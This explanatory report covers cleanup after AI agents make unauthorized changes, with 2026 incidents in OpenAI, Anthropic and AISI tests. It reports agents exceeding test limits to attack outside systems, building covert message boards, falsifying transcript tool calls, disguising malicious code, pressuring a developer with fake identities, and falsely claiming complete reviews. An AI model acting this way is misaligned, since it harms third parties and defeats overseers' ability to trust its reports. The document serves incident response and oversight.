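CISA's *Remove Known Malware* advises searching for signs of the intruder, such as addresses and certificates, and using each discovery to look for more. It then advises replacing altered files, restoring affected systems to an uncorrupted state, and monitoring them to verify that the malware is gone. CISA's *Rebuild Compromised Host* (2025) describes restoring a machine from a clean image, which ends the intruder's ability to run programs on it or control it remotely, but warns that this can take a lot of resources. The two methods can be combined. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency,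 divides the work into containment, eviction, eradication and rebuilding.

To rebuild a server, the administrator only needs to know which server to replace, not every item the agent left on it. If the agent left 50 items on the shop's server and the administrator knows about 46, removing the known items leaves four, while replacing the server removes all 50. But the shop also needs its recent orders, and anything it copies back could bring an unwanted item with it. If the administrator copies the entire database, a rule the agent hid inside it will come back too. Copying only the order rows and checking them avoids this.

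Rebuilding the server changes nothing outside it. It may not clean the whole machine either, since CISA recommends rebuilding or replacing the hardware for some hard-to-remove infections.

Rebuilding also depends on a copy that the agent couldn't change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends testing whether a copy is protected by using the agent's own credentials. If any identity the agent can use can delete both the data and the backups, the owner should separate those powers. In the tests by Kaya and colleagues, agents with the databases' default permissions caused permanent loss in 392 runs. In 215 of these, the only loss was a backup copy of the orders, stored next to the originals. One task had told the agents to remove everything not on a list, and the list left out the backup.

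Some systems can't be rebuilt the same way twice. *Keep Your Receipts* (Choudhary, 2026) studied a knowledge graph, a network of facts and summaries that a language model had built from 300 medical abstracts, 61 of them from retracted papers. Deleting only the facts taken directly from those papers reduced the share of searches with contaminated results from 32.2% to 28.0%, because the summaries and inferred links remained. Rebuilding the graph without the retracted papers would have been very hard to check, because two builds from the same 300 abstracts differed in 29,475 items, while leaving out the retracted papers changed only 6,248.

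Choudhary instead had the model record the evidence for each item when it created the item. To test these records, Choudhary removed the cited evidence and asked the model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion. Records for whole summaries were wrong about two-thirds of the time, usually because they implied that a summary could be kept when it should have been deleted. When the model recorded evidence for each sentence separately, the records were right 100% of the time in one test and 88% in another. An agent's own records can therefore guide a cleanup, but somebody has to test them first.

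Restoring a saved copy avoids the need to regenerate anything. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) found that an agent restored from a saved version behaved like the original, with differences no larger than those between runs of the original. A newly generated undo did not bring back the old behavior.

### Estimating what the searches missed

The administrator can estimate how many items are still missing by capture-recapture, the method Theodoro used for missing log entries. Suppose the administrator finds 40 items the agent left behind. A colleague searches separately, by a different method, and finds 30, of which 24 are also on the administrator's list. The overlap gives the estimate:

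estimated total = (40 × 30) / 24 = 50

Together they found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different items, so about 4 remain.

The searches have to be independent. If both people start from the same log and have 28 items in common instead of 24, the estimated total falls to about 43. Together they have found 42, so only one seems to be missing, but there may be many more that the log didn't record.

The other method is to check a random sample. Suppose the agent changed 10,000 orders, and the administrator carefully checks 100 of the restored ones, chosen at random, and finds no errors. If a share *p* of all the orders is wrong, the chance of a clean sample is about (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

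*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

So as many as 3% of the orders, or 300, could still be wrong. With a clean sample of only five, the bound would be 45%. A bound of 3% may be good enough for order numbers, if the shop can deal with the remaining errors when customers call. But the shop should check every administrator account, because one unwanted account is enough to undo the whole cleanup.

Neither method can count items that no search could find. Suppose the sub-agent also pasted customer records into ten websites that tidy addresses, and the shop has no record of this. There are then 60 items, but the two searches still find 40 and 30 with 24 in common, so the estimate is still 50. The random sample also misses these copies, because the administrator draws it from the shop's own orders.

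### Asking an outsider to delete data

If the shop does learn of the websites, it can ask their owners to delete the records. An owner might send back a signed statement, a log or even a video of the deletion. But a dishonest owner could copy the records to another disk before deleting them and send the same evidence, so the evidence can't prove that no copy remains.

Computer scientists have designed proofs of secure erasure, but these rely on assumptions that a website doesn't meet. Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed one in 2010 for small devices such as sensors. A checker sends the device enough random data to fill its whole memory, and the device has to show that it is storing all of it. Random data can't be compressed, so it leaves no room for the old contents. The proof works only if the checker knows exactly how much memory the device has and the device can't get help from another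 computer during the test. Even then, it covers only that device, and somebody may have copied the contents earlier.

Quantum encryption can avoid the copying problem because nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. But the shop's customer records are ordinary data, which can be copied.

The shop has a better option for data that others store for it but don't need to read, such as backups. If it encrypts the data before sending it and keeps the only key, it can later make every copy unreadable by destroying the key. It then only needs to be sure that no copy of the key is left. This wouldn't have helped with the address websites, which had to read the addresses to tidy them.

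### What agents report about their own work

There is little direct evidence on whether an agent can check its own cleanup. Ding and colleagues point out that researchers have studied rollback as a mechanism but have almost never measured how well it works. However, several experiments from 2026 compared agents' reports on tasks other than cleanup with records of what the agents had done or with the state they left behind.

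Agents often check their work but miss their mistakes. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on command-line tasks. The researchers replayed each run up to the agent's first complete solution and graded that solution with the benchmark's official test. The agents checked their solutions in 99.5% of runs but detected only 61% of the wrong solutions. When an agent's check found no error, the solution was correct only 52% of the time.

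Agents also claim to have checked things they never opened. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files, and counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that made the false claim missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had covered every file. Checking a cleanup is similar because the agent has to look at every item on a long list.

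Kaya and colleagues compared agents' reports with the databases the agents had damaged. In 172 of 739 damaging runs (23%), the scoring program found no usable account of the damage. In 123 of those, the agent never wrote a report, nearly always because it ran out of turns. The researchers read the other 49 reports and found that 23 were accurate. The remaining 26 were misleading, about 4% of the 616 reports that agents wrote. This is a minimum, because nobody reread the reports that the program had passed. In this test, missing reports were a bigger problem than misleading ones.

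False claims were much more common in customer service tests. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed runs in which the final database showed that the agent hadn't done what the customer needed. The agent claimed success in 45% of the failed airline runs and 47% of the failed retail runs, but in only 3% of the failed telecom runs. False claims may have been rarer in the telecom tasks because the simulated customer could check the result independently, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

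Having another model read the transcript may not help. Advani asked five models to judge whether agents had succeeded, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. The models tended to believe confident closing messages. Yang, He and colleagues had more success with a detector that checks each claim in a report against the session's records (*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, 2026). They found false or unsupported claims in 37% of 435 reports from real coding sessions, and the detector scored 93% on a measure that accounts for both missed problems and false alarms. But it can only use those records, which may be incomplete.

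A report can also leave something out. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for a file location. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the next 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. It never changed the name back, and nobody reading those reports would have thought to check the account.

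### Who should do the checking

These results suggest that neither the agent that made the changes nor the one that cleaned them up should decide whether the cleanup is complete. A program should use its own read-only account to compare the current state with an earlier record that neither agent could alter. This account may need more read access than the agent had, since some of the restricted accounts in Kaya and colleagues' tests couldn't list the database's contents. The administrator should then explain the differences, because a program can't determine whether a colleague meant to change a price. The agents' transcripts are still useful for deciding where to look. Other companies have to check the systems that only they can see.

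The shop should do this after every cleanup, even if the cleanup agent passed a test beforehand. In one of Khurdi's tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 made unauthorized changes in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single test would show no unauthorized changes 84% of the time, and the shop would need about 18 tests to bring the chance of seeing none below 5%.

The check should end with a written report. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends listing the places and later copies that someone checked, the tests they ran, the places they couldn't access and anything that still matched. The shop might report that both databases match the backup except for 61 new orders and 14 price changes, and that no copying started at midnight. It would also report that two searches suggest about four items are still missing on the server, that the database host hasn't yet confirmed its list of keys, and that nobody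 at the shop can check the address websites.

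## How completely real incidents were reconstructed and cleaned up

In the summer of 2026, several organizations had to answer the shop owner's question for real agents. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each found that agents taking cybersecurity tests had acted on systems outside the test. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other companies and researchers. All four organizations had security specialists and far better records than a shop would, but OpenAI and Anthropic both found more after their first cleanup or search.

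### OpenAI's first cleanup

OpenAI's test machines had no direct connection to the internet. Agents installed software from Artifactory, a package server inside OpenAI's research network. OpenAI later found that agents had been leaving each other notes on this server since May 12, when one of them asked for a file it needed. The notes grew into a message board that no human had planned. Agents could use it without breaking in because OpenAI had given them all the same login. On June 26, agents in a test called ExploitGym also gained administrator access to the server and created accounts for themselves.

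A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On July 4, the agents' traffic brought the server down. The responders who investigated on July 5 found an account and several repositories (collections of packages) that nobody had authorized, along with add-ons that could run commands. They took the server offline, kept its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. On July 6, they brought a rebuilt server online after removing the shared login and blocking the agents' route to administrator access. The tests resumed on July 7.

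The cleanup was fairly thorough, since the responders replaced the server instead of deleting only the items they knew about, and the new server started with none of the agents' messages. But OpenAI says the leaders of the incident response didn't realize at the time that there was a message board, or why it mattered that agents were communicating. On July 8, agents reached the internet through another weakness in the same software and started a new board.

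The rebuild had left two causes in place. Agents could still write messages on the server where other agents would see them, and the models hadn't changed. OpenAI had trained its research model while the old board existed. It found that in rare cases agents had learned during training to communicate through improvised channels, and that training had then reinforced the habit. OpenAI thinks this probably made agents more likely to think of using a message board. If so, part of what remained was in the model, and rebuilding the server couldn't remove it.

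### The break-in and the second cleanup

Between July 10 and July 13, agents got into Hugging Face using credentials they had found on the public internet and weaknesses in the company's systems. They ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets there and downloaded four private code repositories. About 1,200 agents used the new message board and about 700 took part in the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, did the study with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

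The agents also left a usable signing key behind at OpenAI. On July 19, in a separate test, agents running on a different model found the stored key from the earlier activity, along with what they needed to decrypt and use it. Both were in a part of the package server's cache that anyone on the network could read. These agents used the key to make themselves new administrator credentials, which the server accepted. A search for unknown processes and accounts would have missed the danger, because the agents didn't need a hidden program or an old account.

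OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity at 12:03 UTC that day, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and passwords. According to OpenAI's timeline, some pods (groups of containers that run together) created by agents were deleted at 17:11, so a responder who listed the running pods at 17:37 would not have seen them.

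In the first hours of July 20, responders shut down six pods that the models had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. They reinstalled the machines they knew agents had compromised and started rebuilding the whole cluster, its database and its storage. Waiting for permissions to expire would have been a poor alternative because some access tokens that agents obtained on July 9 were valid for a year.

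The list of models to shut down was incomplete too. By July 23, staff had reported shutting down all work that used the family of research models involved and locking away the models' files. On July 29 they found another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family still in use, with little traffic, and shut it down. An accurate inventory of running models would have been enough to find it, whereas finding the leftover key required knowing that a file in a cache was dangerous.

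### How two investigations became one

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent system had broken into its servers, but it didn't know whose system it was. The agents were OpenAI's, but neither company knew this when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

The link came from the second cleanup. Agents had stored files, including Hugging Face credentials, in somebody else's account at a third company, and OpenAI's responders saved those files while removing them from public view. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that on July 20 OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already done so. By OpenAI's account, Hugging Face had already revoked two of them. Hugging Face had also found the storage account and the name of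 OpenAI's package server in its own investigation.

If the responders had deleted the files without saving them, they would have lost the evidence that connected the incidents. Hugging Face would still have had the server's name and the account in its records, but finding someone who recognized them might have taken longer.

Sharing this kind of evidence also makes it easier to list what the agents did. OpenAI could see what its agents had planned and which commands they had sent, and Hugging Face could see what those commands had done to its servers. Until they shared this evidence, neither company could check its list against the other's.

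### What Hugging Face could recover

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company closed the weaknesses the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials it knew the agents had reached. It then began replacing other credentials as a precaution and advised its users to replace their access tokens. It found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models or datasets, and verified that its published software was clean.

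Hugging Face published a fuller timeline on July 27. According to the summary in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), investigators recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The first action was early on July 9 and the last was on the afternoon of July 13. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the last action came after the security team had cut off network access.

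Much of this record came from the agents' own logs. The agents had run their attack through a machine at another company, and Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it while stopping the intrusion, then matched them with logs from its own platform. The agents had encrypted many of their commands and files, and investigators deciphered most but not all of them.

The 17,600 figure therefore counts only the actions Hugging Face recovered, and nobody has published an estimate of how many it didn't. The company is more specific about customers. It says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, all apparently related to cybersecurity tests, and the only customer records they read were operational data about searches. This is probably more useful to customers, because an unrecovered command matters less to them if the platform's own logs show which data left it.

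Reconstructing actions was easier than reconstructing motives. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring program worked so they could trick it. The motive affects where an investigator should look. An agent searching for solutions would be most interested in datasets, but one studying a scoring program might also explore servers that hold no solutions.

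Investigators almost had to use AI because there were so many records to analyze. Hugging Face says AI agents did in hours what would usually have taken days. But the safety filters on the commercial models it tried first blocked real attack commands, because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, so the stolen credentials also stayed in-house. METR's investigators ran into similar filters at OpenAI until OpenAI gave them a version of its model without the filters.

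### Reading 1,300 transcripts

METR's study is the most detailed outside check of any of these incidents. Two METR staff members and the Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI between July 29 and August 16. Their main sources were a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning.

The board came from a part of the package server's cache that held about 20 million entries. About 1.2 million of them began with the two letters that agents used to mark messages. Most of those were fragments of files that agents had split up to fit. The investigators reassembled about 6,000 files and counted about 63,000 separate messages. They also worked with an OpenAI researcher to examine the other 18.8 million entries, which didn't look like deliberate communication.

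The transcripts were harder to collect in full. On their second visit, the investigators had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for known signs of the attack. They took 15 messages about the attack from the board and traced only three to the agents that posted them. OpenAI did the same with about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them. Allowing for some it had overlooked, it estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

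OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts, partly overlapping with the first set, from a broader search for any ExploitGym run that mentioned the location of the message board. The investigators learned only from this set that agents had succeeded in falsifying some of the tool calls in their own transcripts. An investigator who collects only records that match known parts of an attack will tend to miss the unknown parts.

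To measure what was still missing, METR randomly sampled 100 messages, excluding files, that agents had posted between July 7 and July 13. An AI agent then searched all the transcripts for the action that had produced each message. It found the action for 93 messages, only the likely agent for six, and neither for one. Most of the six were sent after a transcript had ended or during a period whose record was lost when an agent's container was reset. One agent whose container had been reset noticed messages on the board that it didn't remember sending.

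A background process posted one of the six messages about three and a half hours after its agent's transcript ended. METR found the tool call that started the process, but the transcript didn't mention the message. The investigators think the agent was probably still running and the end of its transcript was missing, though the container may have kept running after the agent stopped. Either way, a list of the agent's effects based on the transcript would have left out this message, much as the shop's transcript leaves out whatever the sync process did later.

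METR's results are easy to confuse because several of them are above 90%:

| Result | What it measures | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Well over 95% | The share of board activity that came from agents whose transcripts METR had | Agents that joined the attack without using the board |
| A bit over 90% | The share of board activity that those transcripts actually contain | Periods lost to resets and to transcripts that ended early |
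| About 7% | The share of transcripts with at least one falsified tool call | Falsification too subtle to notice |
| At least 95% | OpenAI's estimate of how much of the agents' unauthorized communication through the package server was on this board | Messages and files that agents exchanged through outside services |

The first two results come from the same sample. If METR has an agent's transcript except for the last hour, the agent counts toward the first result, but its activity in that hour doesn't count toward the second. With only 100 messages sampled, the share traceable to an exact action could plausibly be as low as 87%.

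The 7%, which represents at least 96 transcripts, is about accuracy, so it shouldn't be subtracted from the other figures. All the falsified calls METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, and it found no case where an agent had changed an entry after it was written. METR couldn't rule out more ambitious tampering, which might leave no trace in a transcript. In a report published the same day, OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's count, unless OpenAI was referring to a different set of logs or attempts.

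The copy of the board may also be incomplete. OpenAI made it on July 20, the day after agents regained administrator access to the server. That access would have made it easier for them to delete messages. METR thinks deletion was unlikely, because agents had little reason to do it and METR never saw an attempt succeed, but it didn't have the transcripts from July 19 to check.

### Limits and cost of the investigation

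OpenAI and METR agreed to limit the investigation to June 26 through July 13, and nearly all the transcripts date from July 7 or later. The investigation did not cover the earlier message boards, the events of July 19 or the cleanup, so METR and Redwood can't say whether the cleanup removed everything. But OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says that nothing important to the conclusions was removed, apart from the cases noted in the text.

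METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it about $400,000 worth of free access to its models, or around $300 per transcript. This doesn't include the time of the investigators or of the OpenAI staff who assembled the data. Few companies would pay this much to find out what an agent did, but most will have shorter transcripts than these, many of which ran to millions of tokens.

Most of the money went toward running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read the transcripts. The investigators couldn't have done this by hand in six days, but they had to trust much of Sol's output. Sol missed a large amount of data in making an early chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it didn't make clear that an agent had given a malicious code change an innocent description.

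METR also had reason to be cautious about Sol's analysis, because Sol was one of the models under investigation. About 5% of the agents in the attack were running on it. METR found no specific sign that Sol had lied in its analysis, but isn't confident that it would have noticed.

### Accounts that later agents reused

AISI's case was much smaller. Its researchers ran cybersecurity exercises 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave the agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorized actions aimed at real people or organizations across 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious sequence, an agent created several false identities and used them to press a volunteer developer to accept harmful code, but the developer refused.

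The agents' actions began on July 25. On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and within an hour the team had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. That stopped the agents, but their accounts, messages and code remained on GitHub, a public site for sharing software. AISI needed GitHub's help to remove them and to notify the users the agents had contacted.

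One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same exercise and giving instructions for using its accounts and files. Later agents found these messages and used an account from one run in another, so AISI couldn't treat each run as a separate incident with its own list of effects.

Anthropic and OpenAI had similar cases. While attacking a company, one of Anthropic's agents found user accounts there that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left. At OpenAI, agents running on another model used the leftover signing key when it was six days old. This is a reason to suspend every agent that can reach the same systems before starting the cleanup, as AISI did.

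After somebody publicly challenged the agent on GitHub, it also edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Anyone who looked only at the edited pages could have misjudged what the developer had originally seen. AISI could compare those pages with the agents' transcripts, but the developer could not.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says some actions had limited effects. It credits human judgment for much of this. For example, a member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it only on an isolated system. AISI has begun auditing its past tests because its team detected this activity through general security monitoring rather than a system built to watch the tests.

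### Incidents that nobody had noticed

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past test runs in which its models might have had internet access. It started the review on July 23 and by the next day had found three incidents, involving six runs. The earliest was from April. One was the case in which Claude published a malicious package. On July 27, Anthropic notified the three organizations whose systems its models had entered. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

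For about three months, the only useful record of some of these effects was in transcripts that nobody was checking. Companies that run agents may have to search their own records and notify outsiders instead of waiting for complaints.

In August, while gathering transcripts to give to METR, Anthropic noticed a set of runs with internet access that the first search had missed. It reported in September that these contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered another organization's systems, collected credentials, changed settings to make access easier and read one person's personal information. Anthropic discovered the incident about seven months after it happened.

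In this incident, the model accidentally made its intended target unreachable, recognized that the task was now impossible and tried to abort. A fault in the harness prevented this, and the model tried to stop seven more times before the session ran out of tokens. If the abort command had worked, the organization would probably have had nothing to clean up.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. It provides much stronger evidence than the first search, partly because it rediscovered every known case. But it doesn't show how many milder incidents there were, and it relied on an AI model to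 recognize incidents.

Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have caught the other incidents but missed the one involving the malicious package, because they relied on Claude's repeated statements that the internet was simulated. A reviewer that also checked whether the addresses were real might have caught it.

Further analysis also found more effects of a known incident. Anthropic's July account of an attack by Claude Opus 4.7 said the model had extracted credentials and accessed several hundred rows of a company's data. The September report adds that the model modified records, downloaded all the users' email addresses and deleted a user account.

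METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with at least eight weeks of access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff. It has also searched its own tests, and METR (2026) reported at the end of August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. Anthropic's experience is a reason to wait for the fuller search before relying on this result.

### Why these tests are an imperfect guide to ordinary use

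All three organizations that ran the tests had deliberately switched off protections that customers normally have, to measure the most a model could do. OpenAI's agents ran without the filters that block dangerous requests, the usual instructions to stay within bounds, or the second model that can review risky tool calls. When OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with its standard instructions and harness, it found that agents' tendency to attack outside infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic estimates that its filters would have blocked the first three incidents it found.

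The tasks were also unusual, because they required agents to break into something and some were impossible. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Many of the agents could also keep working for days, alongside tens of thousands of others. By contrast, a shop's agent moving a database has little reason to look for a way out of its server.

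In Anthropic's later simulation of the malicious-package incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the tests don't establish how they would behave on the real internet. They might be more careful there, or they might wrongly conclude that it was simulated, as Mythos 5 did.

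The newer models' improvement is also open to interpretation. On August 31, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it was still analyzing AISI's case as well as its own. By October, both organizations had studied it further. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive of the models they tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have had better training, or they may have recognized that they were being tested. If they recognized the tests, a low rate of misbehavior there would be weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

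The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often agents do this kind of thing, but better evidence of how hard the cleanup is. Shared logins, copied keys and accounts at other companies would make cleanup just as hard if an agent had created or misused them by mistake.

In some ways, an ordinary company would find this work harder. The testers had kept long transcripts, usually with the model's full reasoning, which customers often can't see. They could also stop every test and rebuild test machines without losing customer orders. But a single agent doing office work would normally leave much less to trace and clean up than 700 agents attacking a company together.

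### The incidents side by side

| Incident | What investigators found | Who found it | How late | What was missing | What they removed or replaced | What they couldn't reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research network | Unauthorized administrator access and a message board | OpenAI, after monitoring alerts | 9 days after agents first gained administrator access; 11 days after the new board appeared | At first, the board's significance; later, leftover key material and a checkpoint still in use | 6 pods, 311 repositories and 22 administrator accounts; then a full rebuild of the cluster | Agents had read 956 secrets, though replacing a secret makes the old one useless |
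| Hugging Face | About 17,600 actions by agents | Hugging Face; OpenAI identified the agents a week later | About 2 days after agents first ran commands there | Some agent logs and the contents of some encrypted material | Compromised machines and affected credentials | Agents had copied four private code repositories and accessed five customer datasets |
| AISI's tests | 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs | AISI's security team | Up to 3 days | A completed audit of earlier tests | Accounts and files on GitHub, with GitHub's help | People had already received the agents' messages |
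| Anthropic's first three incidents | Access to three organizations' systems in six runs | Anthropic, by searching old runs | Up to 3 months | A set of transcripts with internet access | The malicious package, which its registry removed; the organizations had to clean their own systems | Agents had read users' data |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | Access to another organization's system | Anthropic, while gathering transcripts for METR | About 7 months | An analysis as detailed as for the other three | Anthropic notified the organization, which had to reverse the changed settings itself | The agent had read one person's personal information |
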